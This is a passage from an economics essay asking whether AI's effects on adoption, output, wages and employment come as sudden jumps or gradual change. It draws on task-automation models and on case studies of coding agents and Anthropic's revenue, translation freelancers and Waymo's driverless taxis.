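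A firm's size still matters if it has to pay to connect AI to its own records. The earlier tax firm expected to prepare 20,000 returns, and a $600,000 connection raised its break-even success rate to 50 percent. With the same connection, a firm that expects 100,000 returns would break even at 26 percent, and a firm that expects 10,000 would break even at 80 percent. If success rates rise by ten percentage points a year, the smallest firm adopts AI more than five years after the largest.

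### What an aggregate jump requires

The share of users who have adopted AI at any time is the share whose break-even points AI has passed. Adoption is therefore sudden only if those points lie close together relative to the speed of progress. If they follow a bell curve,

years from 10% to 90% adoption = 2.56 × standard deviation of break-even points ÷ AI progress per year.

Suppose AI's score on some measure rises by five points a year. If the break-even points have a standard deviation of ten points, this part of adoption takes about five years. With a standard deviation of one point, it takes about six months.

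General AI models could bring break-even dates closer together than earlier machines did. A better reaper did nothing for a weaver, so farms and mills could mechanise at quite different speeds. A better language model may help an insurance office and a law firm on the same day. But even when AI improves at both kinds of work together, the two offices may need very different levels of performance to break even.

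In the MIT ratings, AI's success rate was about 20 percentage points lower in legal work than in written tasks related to repair, a gap equal to only about two years of progress at ten points a year. If all employers needed the same success rate, much written work could cross its break-even point within a few years.

Employers need different success rates, though, and on that study's trend, going from 50 to 98 percent success takes nine years, a much longer delay. The cost of mistakes may therefore spread adoption over more years than the difficulty of the work does. The real spread is probably even wider, because averages leave out differences between tasks.

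### Growth without a threshold

Output could also accelerate sharply with no bunching at all. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy that combines many small tasks, some of which machines can do. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task's output makes up for less of another's. If it is 0.5, tasks are poor substitutes for one another. If machines can also do their tasks in unlimited quantities for free, the equations reduce to

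output = 1 ÷ f²,

where f is the share of tasks left to people, and output is 1 when people do everything.

When f falls to a half, output is four times as high. Free tasks no longer limit production, so only half as many tasks limit it, which doubles output. The people who did the free tasks also move to the remaining ones, which then have twice as many workers, and this doubles output again. When f is a tenth, each effect multiplies output by ten, so it is 100 times as high.

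Suppose machines take over another 5 percent of the original tasks every year. Output grows by about 11 percent in the first year, by 23 percent in the year when people's share of the tasks falls from 50 to 45 percent, and by 300 percent when it falls from 10 to 5 percent. The gains grow, even though no individual task is special and the pace of automation is constant, because the same number of tasks is an ever larger fraction of the tasks people still do.

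This economy would pass Christiano's test for gradual change. Output first doubles within four years as people's share falls from about 68 percent to 48. It first doubles within one year about a decade later, as the share falls from about 17 percent to 12. Under these assumptions, the economy would fail the test only if automation went from nothing to everything in less than about five years.

The formula can imply steady growth rather than acceleration. If people's share of tasks falls by 1 percent of its current level each year, so each year's drop is smaller than the last, output grows by about 2 percent a year. This is roughly what happens in Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" simulation, which resembles the past century in advanced countries.

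### How bottlenecks change the result

The multiples of four and 100 depend on displaced workers being equally productive in their new tasks. If they stopped working instead, output would rise only by a factor of 1 ÷ f, which is two when half of tasks are left to people and ten when a tenth are. Much of the gain therefore comes from displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks. The gain would also be smaller with a lower elasticity. At 0.2, with workers still moving freely, output with a tenth of tasks left to people would be about 18 times as high instead of 100.

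A stronger objection is that machines are not free and an economy has a limited number of them. Korinek and Suh's full equation allows for this by including the amount of capital, meaning machines, computers and buildings. The table compares an economy where machines are free with two where the amount of capital is fixed. In the table, one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one unit of labour, and the elasticity is 0.5.

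| Share of tasks left to people | Output, free machines | Output, capital equal to labour | Output, capital ten times labour | Wage, capital ten times labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 25% | 16 | 2 | 8.4 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 100 | 2 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 5% | 400 | 2 | 11 | 1 |

With equal amounts of capital and labour, full automation only doubles output, because the machines amount to a second workforce of the same size. With ten times as much capital, output rises elevenfold. In both cases, output stops growing before the last task is automated. Getting closer to the first column requires building more machines, which takes time and savings.

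Some bottlenecks would remain even then, because nobody can make more land or minerals. Korinek and Suh consider an economy in which such fixed resources receive 10 percent of income. Doubling all other inputs raises output by only about 87 percent, and growth from automation alone eventually stops. They also consider a case in which automated research keeps improving technology and growth speeds up without limit.

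### Why wages can fall while output rises

Wages, shown in the last column of the table, cross a threshold that doesn't appear in the output figures. They rise at first because people concentrate on fewer tasks and machines make the rest of production cheap. They peak when machines can do roughly 70 percent of tasks, then fall back to their starting level, even though output is by then eleven times as high.

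Korinek and Suh show that labour stops being scarcer than capital when the share of tasks machines can do reaches

capital ÷ (capital + labour).

With ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is about 91 percent. Beyond that point too few tasks are left to keep everybody busy, so some people have to do work that machines can also do. Competition then brings every worker's pay down to what a machine earns. The threshold does not depend on the elasticity of substitution.

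If the elasticity is 0.2 instead of 0.5, wages drop by about 85 percent as the automated share goes from 83 to 91 percent. That would take eight years if machines took over one percentage point of tasks a year, and about five months at 20 points a year. Even at the faster rate, wages would fall continuously, without a sudden jump.

A true jump happens only if capital keeps up with automation. In the extreme case where investors instantly build every machine worth having, wages keep rising until people have very little work left. When machines take over the last of it, wages collapse at once to what a machine earns. Gap-filling makes this collapse larger because it had made the remaining human work so valuable.

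In the simulations, wages collapse before automation is complete. If machines take over all tasks within five years, the collapse comes after about three. In another scenario, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but can't do the rest for many years. Wages again collapse early, because the economy has not yet built enough machines to make labour scarce, but they begin to recover around the ninth year. A collapse in wages would therefore not prove that people had permanently lost their advantage.

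### From first impact to full automation

Korinek and Suh take the pace of automation as given. *GATE* (2025), a simulation model from Epoch AI, derives it from the growth of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better software. The key quantity is the gap between the effective compute needed for the first significant impact on the economy and the amount needed for full automation. Within that gap, each tenfold increase automates the same additional share of tasks, so a smaller gap means that automation spreads faster once it begins.

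The default gap is a little under six tenfold increases in effective compute, over which the automated share rises from 10 to 100 percent. Each tenfold increase therefore adds about 15 percentage points. If the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, and software keeps becoming three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. The economy would then cross the gap in a little over five years. If the gap were a single tenfold increase, it would take about 11 months.

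We cannot use GATE to judge which of these is more likely, because its users choose the size of the gap and its equation assumes that automation is smooth. Epoch AI acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the gap's size. The model also leaves out the creation of new kinds of task and many differences between existing ones, which could spread automation over a longer period.

### When AI replaces whole firms

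Gap-filling works best when people and AI are productive in the same organisation. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines what happens when they are not. In its model, firms can employ people, rent copies of an AI system or combine the two, and the lowest-cost producers survive.

Suppose an all-human firm and an all-AI firm each produce 100 units per worker, counting each copy of the AI as a worker, and that a person and a copy cost the same. If a firm with equal numbers of both produces 120 per worker, mixed firms win, and they can replace people gradually as AI improves. If the mixed firm produces only 80, people and AI work in separate firms. In the model with one type of worker, once AI firms are in the market, human firms keep everybody employed as long as

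human output per worker ÷ lowest acceptable wage > AI output per copy ÷ price of a copy.

When improvements in AI reverse the inequality, all the workers lose their jobs at once.

The paper gives an example of each outcome. In both, an AI system has a level of skill at coding and writing and a level of ability to coordinate with others. In the first example, coordination stays fixed while skill rises from 3 to 3.4, and a mixed firm gradually reduces its human specialists from 4.58 to none. (The model allows fractions of a worker.) In the second, skill stays fixed at 4 while coordination improves. When coordination reaches about 0.85, firms that use only AI undercut the human firms, and employment of specialists drops from twelve to zero.

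In the second example, a test of coding and writing would show no progress. Imas and colleagues therefore warn that an improvement in coordination too small to appear on any benchmark could reorganise an economy close to its tipping point. Even very large gains in skill might change little in an economy far from that point.

Jobs disappear suddenly partly because the workers are so similar. All twelve specialists are equally productive and have the same lowest acceptable wage, so they share one break-even point. If they differed, human firms would close at different times. The switch also happens when both kinds of firm produce at the same cost, so employment can drop suddenly without a sudden change in the total gain to the economy. Where AI firms already compete with human ones, pay falls toward the lowest acceptable wage before the jobs disappear, which gives workers some warning.

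The two patterns can also follow one another. In one of the paper's examples, AI works best with people at first, but better coordination later makes it work best with copies of itself. In that case, unemployment could rise gradually and then spike, so Ngo's argument might hold for years before failing.

Current AI systems seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates in which ten times as many AI agents produce only about three to five times as much. In their model, a single AI firm could take over a very large market if output grew faster than the number of agents. They plot an abrupt fall in wages at that point, but prove it only for a market that grows without limit. They also note that regulation and competition between AI providers would probably prevent such extreme concentration.

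### The drop-in worker

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a different reason in 2024 to expect a jump. He predicted that developers would build a "drop-in remote worker", an AI system that could join a company like a new remote employee, using the same software and messages. Weaker models need far more preparation, because a company has to connect them to its data and change its procedures. Aschenbrenner thought this could take so long that the drop-in worker would arrive before companies had made full use of earlier models. Companies would then get several years of unused gains at once.

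This is the same kind of jump in net value that the tax firm would get from a free standard connection. A drop-in worker would bring it to every firm held back only by the cost of connecting, even if the new system were no better at the work. Differences in size would also no longer spread adoption over several years.

Some of the evidence since 2024 fits the idea of unused gains. Imas and colleagues report that leading models match or beat experienced professionals on 48 to 71 percent of the self-contained tasks in GDPval, an OpenAI test that covers 44 occupations. But research on chatbot use has found very little change in overall earnings or hours. Much of that research predates AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own.

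However, companies may get little from a model because it isn't good enough, rather than because they have been slow to integrate it. In tests by the company Mercor, which cover fields such as banking and law, models scored 67 percent on single-step tasks but only 24 percent on work with several steps. To the extent that this explains the small effects, large gains would have to come from better models, not just from making current ones easier to integrate as drop-in workers.

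Freelance websites offer a more direct test, because customers there buy one piece of work at a time and have little to integrate. If integration is what slows AI down, AI's effects should appear there first. Imas and colleagues report that disruption has been greatest on these sites, where the number of jobs and freelancers' earnings fell after generative AI arrived. In exposed occupations across the economy, junior employment has fallen by between 7.7 and 19 percent, mostly through reduced hiring, while senior employment has remained stable or grown. The greater disruption on freelance sites supports Aschenbrenner's premise, but not conclusively, because freelance jobs may also be easier for AI than other work, and the ones that remained tended to be more complex.

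Companies can also reduce the later jump by preparing now. If a firm sets up access to its records for a weak model, the same access will often work for a better one. New firms can avoid much of the expense by organising themselves around AI from the beginning. Imas and colleagues cite research finding that such start-ups employ 25 percent fewer people than comparable firms. As more of these start-ups enter a market, AI's share of the work can rise before established companies reorganise.

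None of this evidence shows a general drop-in worker in wide use, so it does not yet test the jump. Aschenbrenner thought such a system plausible by 2027. Even if it arrives by then, it would remove the cost of connecting AI but not the cost of its mistakes, so employers that can't tolerate errors might still wait years.

There may also be too little computing power for everyone to adopt it at once. Under GATE's default figures for the start of 2025, all the computing power available for running AI could have matched only about 10,000 people at the tasks hardest for machines. That estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction. The supply has grown since then, and easier tasks need far less computing power. But building a new chip factory has typically taken about two years, so a sudden rush of demand for drop-in workers would raise the price of computing, and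 the employers with the least to gain would have to wait.

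## Three cases: programming, translation and driving

AI already does much of the work in programming and translation, and in some American cities it drives taxis without a human driver. If the threshold argument is right, AI's capability in these occupations should have risen steadily while use, revenue or employment departed from its earlier trend.

### Coding agents and Anthropic's revenue

Programmers have had AI help since 2022, when tools began to suggest the next few lines as they typed. A coding agent takes on a whole task, editing files and running the program itself. Many programmers felt that agents became far more useful around the end of 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that benchmarks, independent evaluations and practitioners' reviews all treated two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) and Opus 4.6 (February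 2026), as a step change. An economist quoted by MIT Sloan had heard that developers now did in minutes "what used to take an entire day". *Agentic Much?* (2026) searched 129,134 software projects on GitHub for traces left by agents and estimated adoption at 16 to 23 percent, although the tools were only a few months old.

Over the same months, Anthropic's run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or about six points in five months. The run rate more than quintupled while general capability improved at its usual pace, which is what a payoff threshold would produce.

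A run rate can exaggerate a good month, so the quarterly revenue in Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing is a better test. Sacra, a research firm, gives the figures for 2026 and the totals for 2025. Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) has the first quarter of 2025, and *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) has the first half. Subtraction gives the other quarters:

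| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38 billion | |
| Q2 2025 | $0.78 billion | about 110% |
| Q3 2025 | $1.4 billion | 77% |
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | 47% |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | 132% |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% |

Revenue's growth rate fell throughout 2025, tripled for two quarters, and then returned to exactly what it had been before the jump. If revenue had kept growing at 47 percent a quarter, it would have been about $4.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and would have taken about seven more months to reach $11.6 billion. By AI Impacts' method, the discontinuity is therefore about seven months, or about three months if the trend is taken to be the average growth over 2025.

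The yearly figures show no break. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, growing about ninefold and then twelvefold. If the last quarter of 2026 only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, an elevenfold rise. Continuing to grow tenfold a year is remarkable for a company of that size, and something must have kept customers buying. But extending the yearly trend would have given roughly the right figures.

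### Price, capacity and customers

Revenue can also surge for reasons largely unrelated to a capability threshold, such as a fall in price. However, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers in the first half of 2026, up from 12 cents a year earlier. A company growing by charging low prices would not usually have such high margins, though Anthropic's costs may have fallen even faster than its prices.

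Price cuts don't explain much of the slowdown in the third quarter either. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Without them, and with the same usage, growth would have been 52 percent instead of 47 percent.

The arrival of new computers is another possible explanation for the rise in sales, but it seems insufficient on its own. Anthropic says that demand has consistently exceeded its computing capacity, which would let it sell more whenever it added capacity. But between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, its revenue rose 14-fold while its spending on serving customers rose only 2.3-fold, and that spending became a smaller share of its computing budget. The shortage probably held revenue back, in which case demand rose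 even more abruptly than sales did.

The customer figures fit a threshold somewhat better. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), the number of customers who had spent at least $100,000 in the past twelve months rose from about 950 to 11,900 in a year, and existing customers' spending rose about ninefold. The spread of AI to new firms can't explain that second increase. Existing customers evidently found much more for AI to do or gave it to many more of their staff, but the figures don't show which.

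Some of that spending may have been wasteful. The Hindustan Times article describes a short-lived craze for "tokenmaxxing", or using as much AI as possible, after which companies began to limit their engineers' use. Revenue also depends heavily on a few buyers. Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). If two or three large technology companies change their policies on AI tools at the same time, Anthropic's revenue will change whether or not AI has passed anyone's break-even point.

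Customers can also switch between AI companies. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose tenfold from early August, as Anthropic's growth slowed. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the slower quarter partly to Anthropic models that people disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors that its growth accelerated to $50 billion a year after Astra. When customers can switch easily, a small lead in quality can make one company's revenue jump while the industry's total rises more smoothly.

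Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for coding tools is nearing saturation. That would also fit a threshold, since growth should slow once most of the programmers who stand to gain have switched. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion in July. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts it at about $81 billion at the end of October, a rise of about 25% in three months. One more slow quarter would not settle whether saturation or competition is the cause.

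### What the developers produced

Revenue doesn't measure what customers got for their money. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at one customer, a medium-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the software, which other developers normally review before they merge it.

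The company reached that point in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Hardly anything changed when the order went out. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, reached 1.5 times its old level after three months, and was double its old level after nine.

Those figures include improvements that might have happened anyway. The researchers' main estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46 percent. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of roughly 14 to 18 percent, but neither gain is clearly different from zero by the usual standard. The researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

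If coding agents crossed a threshold in late 2025, output should have jumped after Opus 4.5 came out. The researchers looked for a jump but couldn't isolate one. When they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, when no new model came out, it seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones. Each release coincided with a steep rise in AI use across the company, so the data can't show whether there was a threshold.

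The share of pull requests that the company labels as AI-written rose quickly, from almost none to about 90 percent, while output per developer roughly doubled. The steepest rise in AI's share came after Opus 4.5. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

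That comes to about $45 for each additional pull request, not counting the time people spent on reviews. The spending could still be a bargain, since $856 is little compared with a developer's salary. But it shows that an AI company's revenue can rise sharply without a similar increase in what its customers produce.

People at the company also reviewed a smaller share of pull requests, down from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a person wrote a review comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. In the terms used for the tax firm, the company was starting to cross its supervision threshold, but one pull request at a time. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, although that measure misses many kinds of defect.

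AI did not obviously put anyone at the company out of work. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while pull requests per developer doubled, so the number of active developers must have grown by about half. The firm was growing, was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on its use, so other firms may have had less to gain. AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories started since 2022. In older ones the estimated increase was only 12 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

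### More code, fewer releases

A pull request is still only a step toward something people can use. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same week a year earlier. With all three kinds of tool, activity rose by very different amounts at successive stages of production:

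| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (recorded sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Whether AI has transformed programming depends on the measure. The number of lines of code written has exploded, but the number of finished releases shows several years of ordinary improvement.

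The economists attribute the difference to the people who still do the later stages, and estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. To see what such a low figure implies, suppose that the two count equally, so that

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code then raises output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26 percent. Even if AI crossed a sharp threshold in writing code, very little of the extra code would become finished software until AI could also do more of the reviewing and releasing.

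Demirer, Musolff and Yang report that the effects they measured track the launches of major models. This is better evidence of sudden improvement than the single company's data. But their comparison group comes from a year earlier, so other differences between the two years could affect the result. They tried to guard against this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI.

The number of new apps has risen since the middle of 2025, perhaps above its earlier trend. The rise was sharp on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, milder on Google Play and very small on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites, and a growing share of the apps had almost no users. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or people take time to discover good ones. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where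 much of the benefit could be.

### Translation and the inflection point

Machine translation was in wide use long before coding agents. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) used it to test a model in which every occupation has an inflection point. In the model, each improvement in AI leaves workers better off until AI reaches that point, and worse off afterwards.

For example, suppose a client will pay $120 for a good translation of a document, which takes a translator six hours. AI drafts at first shorten the work, and eventually become good enough for the client to use unedited. The client will then pay a translator only for how much better a good translation is than the draft.

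| Translator's hours | Value of the unedited AI draft | Most the client will pay the translator | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $0 | $120 | $20 |
| 4 | $0 | $120 | $30 |
| 3 | $0 | $120 | $40 |
| 2 | $60 | $60 | $30 |
| 1 | $100 | $20 | $20 |

The translator's hourly pay rises with each improvement in AI until it has doubled by the third row, and the next improvement cuts it by a quarter. If the value of the unedited draft rises gradually from zero, pay has a kink at the inflection point but no jump. The example favours translators by assuming they can charge the most that the client will pay. If many translators competed for the same documents, the price might fall as soon as the work got quicker.

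Qiao and colleagues argued that by late 2022 AI had passed the inflection point in translation but not in web development. If so, the launch of ChatGPT should have hurt translators and helped web developers. They found this pattern on a large freelance platform, where translators won fewer jobs and earned less from them, while web developers did better. The comparison covered May 2022 to October 2023, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

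The result is suggestive, but translators and web developers differ in many ways besides the inflection point. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their data come from one platform and that the model makes no numerical predictions. They do not know how to locate the inflection point for a given occupation, so a translator in 2020 could not have used the model to estimate how many years remained before it.

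Other research on freelancers also found losses soon after ChatGPT appeared. The 2025 review describes work by Yilmaz and colleagues, who found that the number of translation and writing jobs fell faster than the number of active freelancers did, so those who stayed faced more competition. In another study in the review, freelancers who offered writing services got 2 percent fewer jobs a month and earned 5 percent less.

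A fall of 5 percent is a break from trend, but it is smaller than the collapse people often imagine when AI overtakes an occupation. These studies cover only the first year or so after ChatGPT, and later models may well have done more damage. But damage should appear first on freelance sites, because clients there have so little to reorganise. Translators who work for hospitals or courts are also accountable for mistakes, so those employers have a much higher threshold for using AI alone.

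Qiao and colleagues chose web developers as the group that still benefits from AI, but it is unclear whether programmers still benefit in 2026. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the number of active developers was still growing while AI wrote about 90 percent of the pull requests, which suggests that those programmers had not reached their inflection point. This is weaker evidence about freelancers who build simple websites, whose clients may now be able to do without them.

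### Driving without a safety driver

Driving has a clearer threshold than programming or translation, because a self-driving taxi saves its operator no money until it can run without a safety driver. Suppose a driver costs $25 an hour, the sensors and computers cost $8, and remote staff who help cars that get stuck cost $3 per car. Leaving out the vehicle itself, an ordinary taxi then costs $25 an hour. A self-driving taxi costs $33 with a safety driver, which is $8 more than the ordinary taxi, and $11 without one, which is $14 less.

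The tax firm could save money with an unreliable system, because checking a return cost much less than preparing one. But a safety driver has to watch the road the whole time and can watch only one car, so checking the system's driving costs as much as driving. Better software therefore saves no money until the car no longer needs a safety driver.

Operators also can't easily tell when the software is good enough. In the United States, road accidents kill a little over one person per hundred million miles driven. If the human rate is 1.2 deaths per hundred million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death before death data alone could give 95 percent confidence that it was safer. Companies and regulators therefore rely on more common events, such as injuries, and both have reason to wait. If regulators grant a driving permit late, net value can jump, as it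 did for the tax firm when a rule was repealed late.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, has crossed this threshold in one place at a time. It opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. California's regulator allowed paid driverless service throughout San Francisco, day and night, in August 2023. Two months later, the state suspended the permits of Waymo's rival Cruise after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. Regulators can therefore move the threshold in either direction overnight by granting or suspending a permit, even when the software hasn't changed.

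*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo ran a commercial driverless service in 13 metropolitan areas by 1 September 2026, including Tampa, San Diego and Denver, which had opened that day. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that in late October it was adding that area within a week, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area. Residents of each new area gained access to driverless taxis in a day, although the national expansion to 13 metropolitan areas took almost six years.

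Waymo's passengers in California took a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to official data cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The record followed a sluggish summer, and Waymo's cars now drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. Ordinary taxis also drive empty between fares, but Waymo's empty miles still suggest that demand, or the company's skill at having cars where people want them, now limits the number of rides in California more than the cars' ability to drive does.

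Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived, according to an analysis by the company Gridwise reported in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). This before-and-after comparison can't show how much of the decline Waymo caused, since the number of drivers and the demand for rides also change for other reasons. But it does suggest how driverless cars might harm drivers. Uber and Lyft drivers are paid by the trip, so a driver who lost some trips to a driverless fleet might lose a fifth of her income while keeping her job.

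### Firms and young workers

If AI had crossed a threshold in many occupations at once, far more firms should have started to use it. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. At that pace, about six percentage points a year, half of firms would use AI in a little under five years.

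The survey counts a firm that uses AI for an occasional letter the same as one that uses it for nearly all its code. A firm already using AI could increase its spending ninefold without changing the total. The steady Census figures are therefore compatible with Anthropic's surge in revenue if firms already using AI increased their use much faster than other firms adopted it.

The best-known evidence on jobs comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who use payroll records to compare workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Their first paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. In their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs was 19 percent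 below that of their peers.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic began to cut back at about the same time. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so a slump in technology hiring could look like an effect of AI. The Stanford economists responded by comparing workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of cuts that fall equally on all its staff. It doesn't remove the effect of cuts that fall mainly on junior programmers, which one would expect if a technology company had hired too many of them.

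The timing does not fit a sharp threshold either. The gap began to open in late 2022, three years before programmers reported that agents had become really useful, and seems to have widened gradually since. If AI is the cause, employers probably stopped hiring for some junior tasks long before AI could do the rest of the job. He and colleagues found no clear difference between junior and senior engineers in how much AI raised their output, so at least at that company, managers could not have justified preferring experienced hires by saying that AI helped them more.
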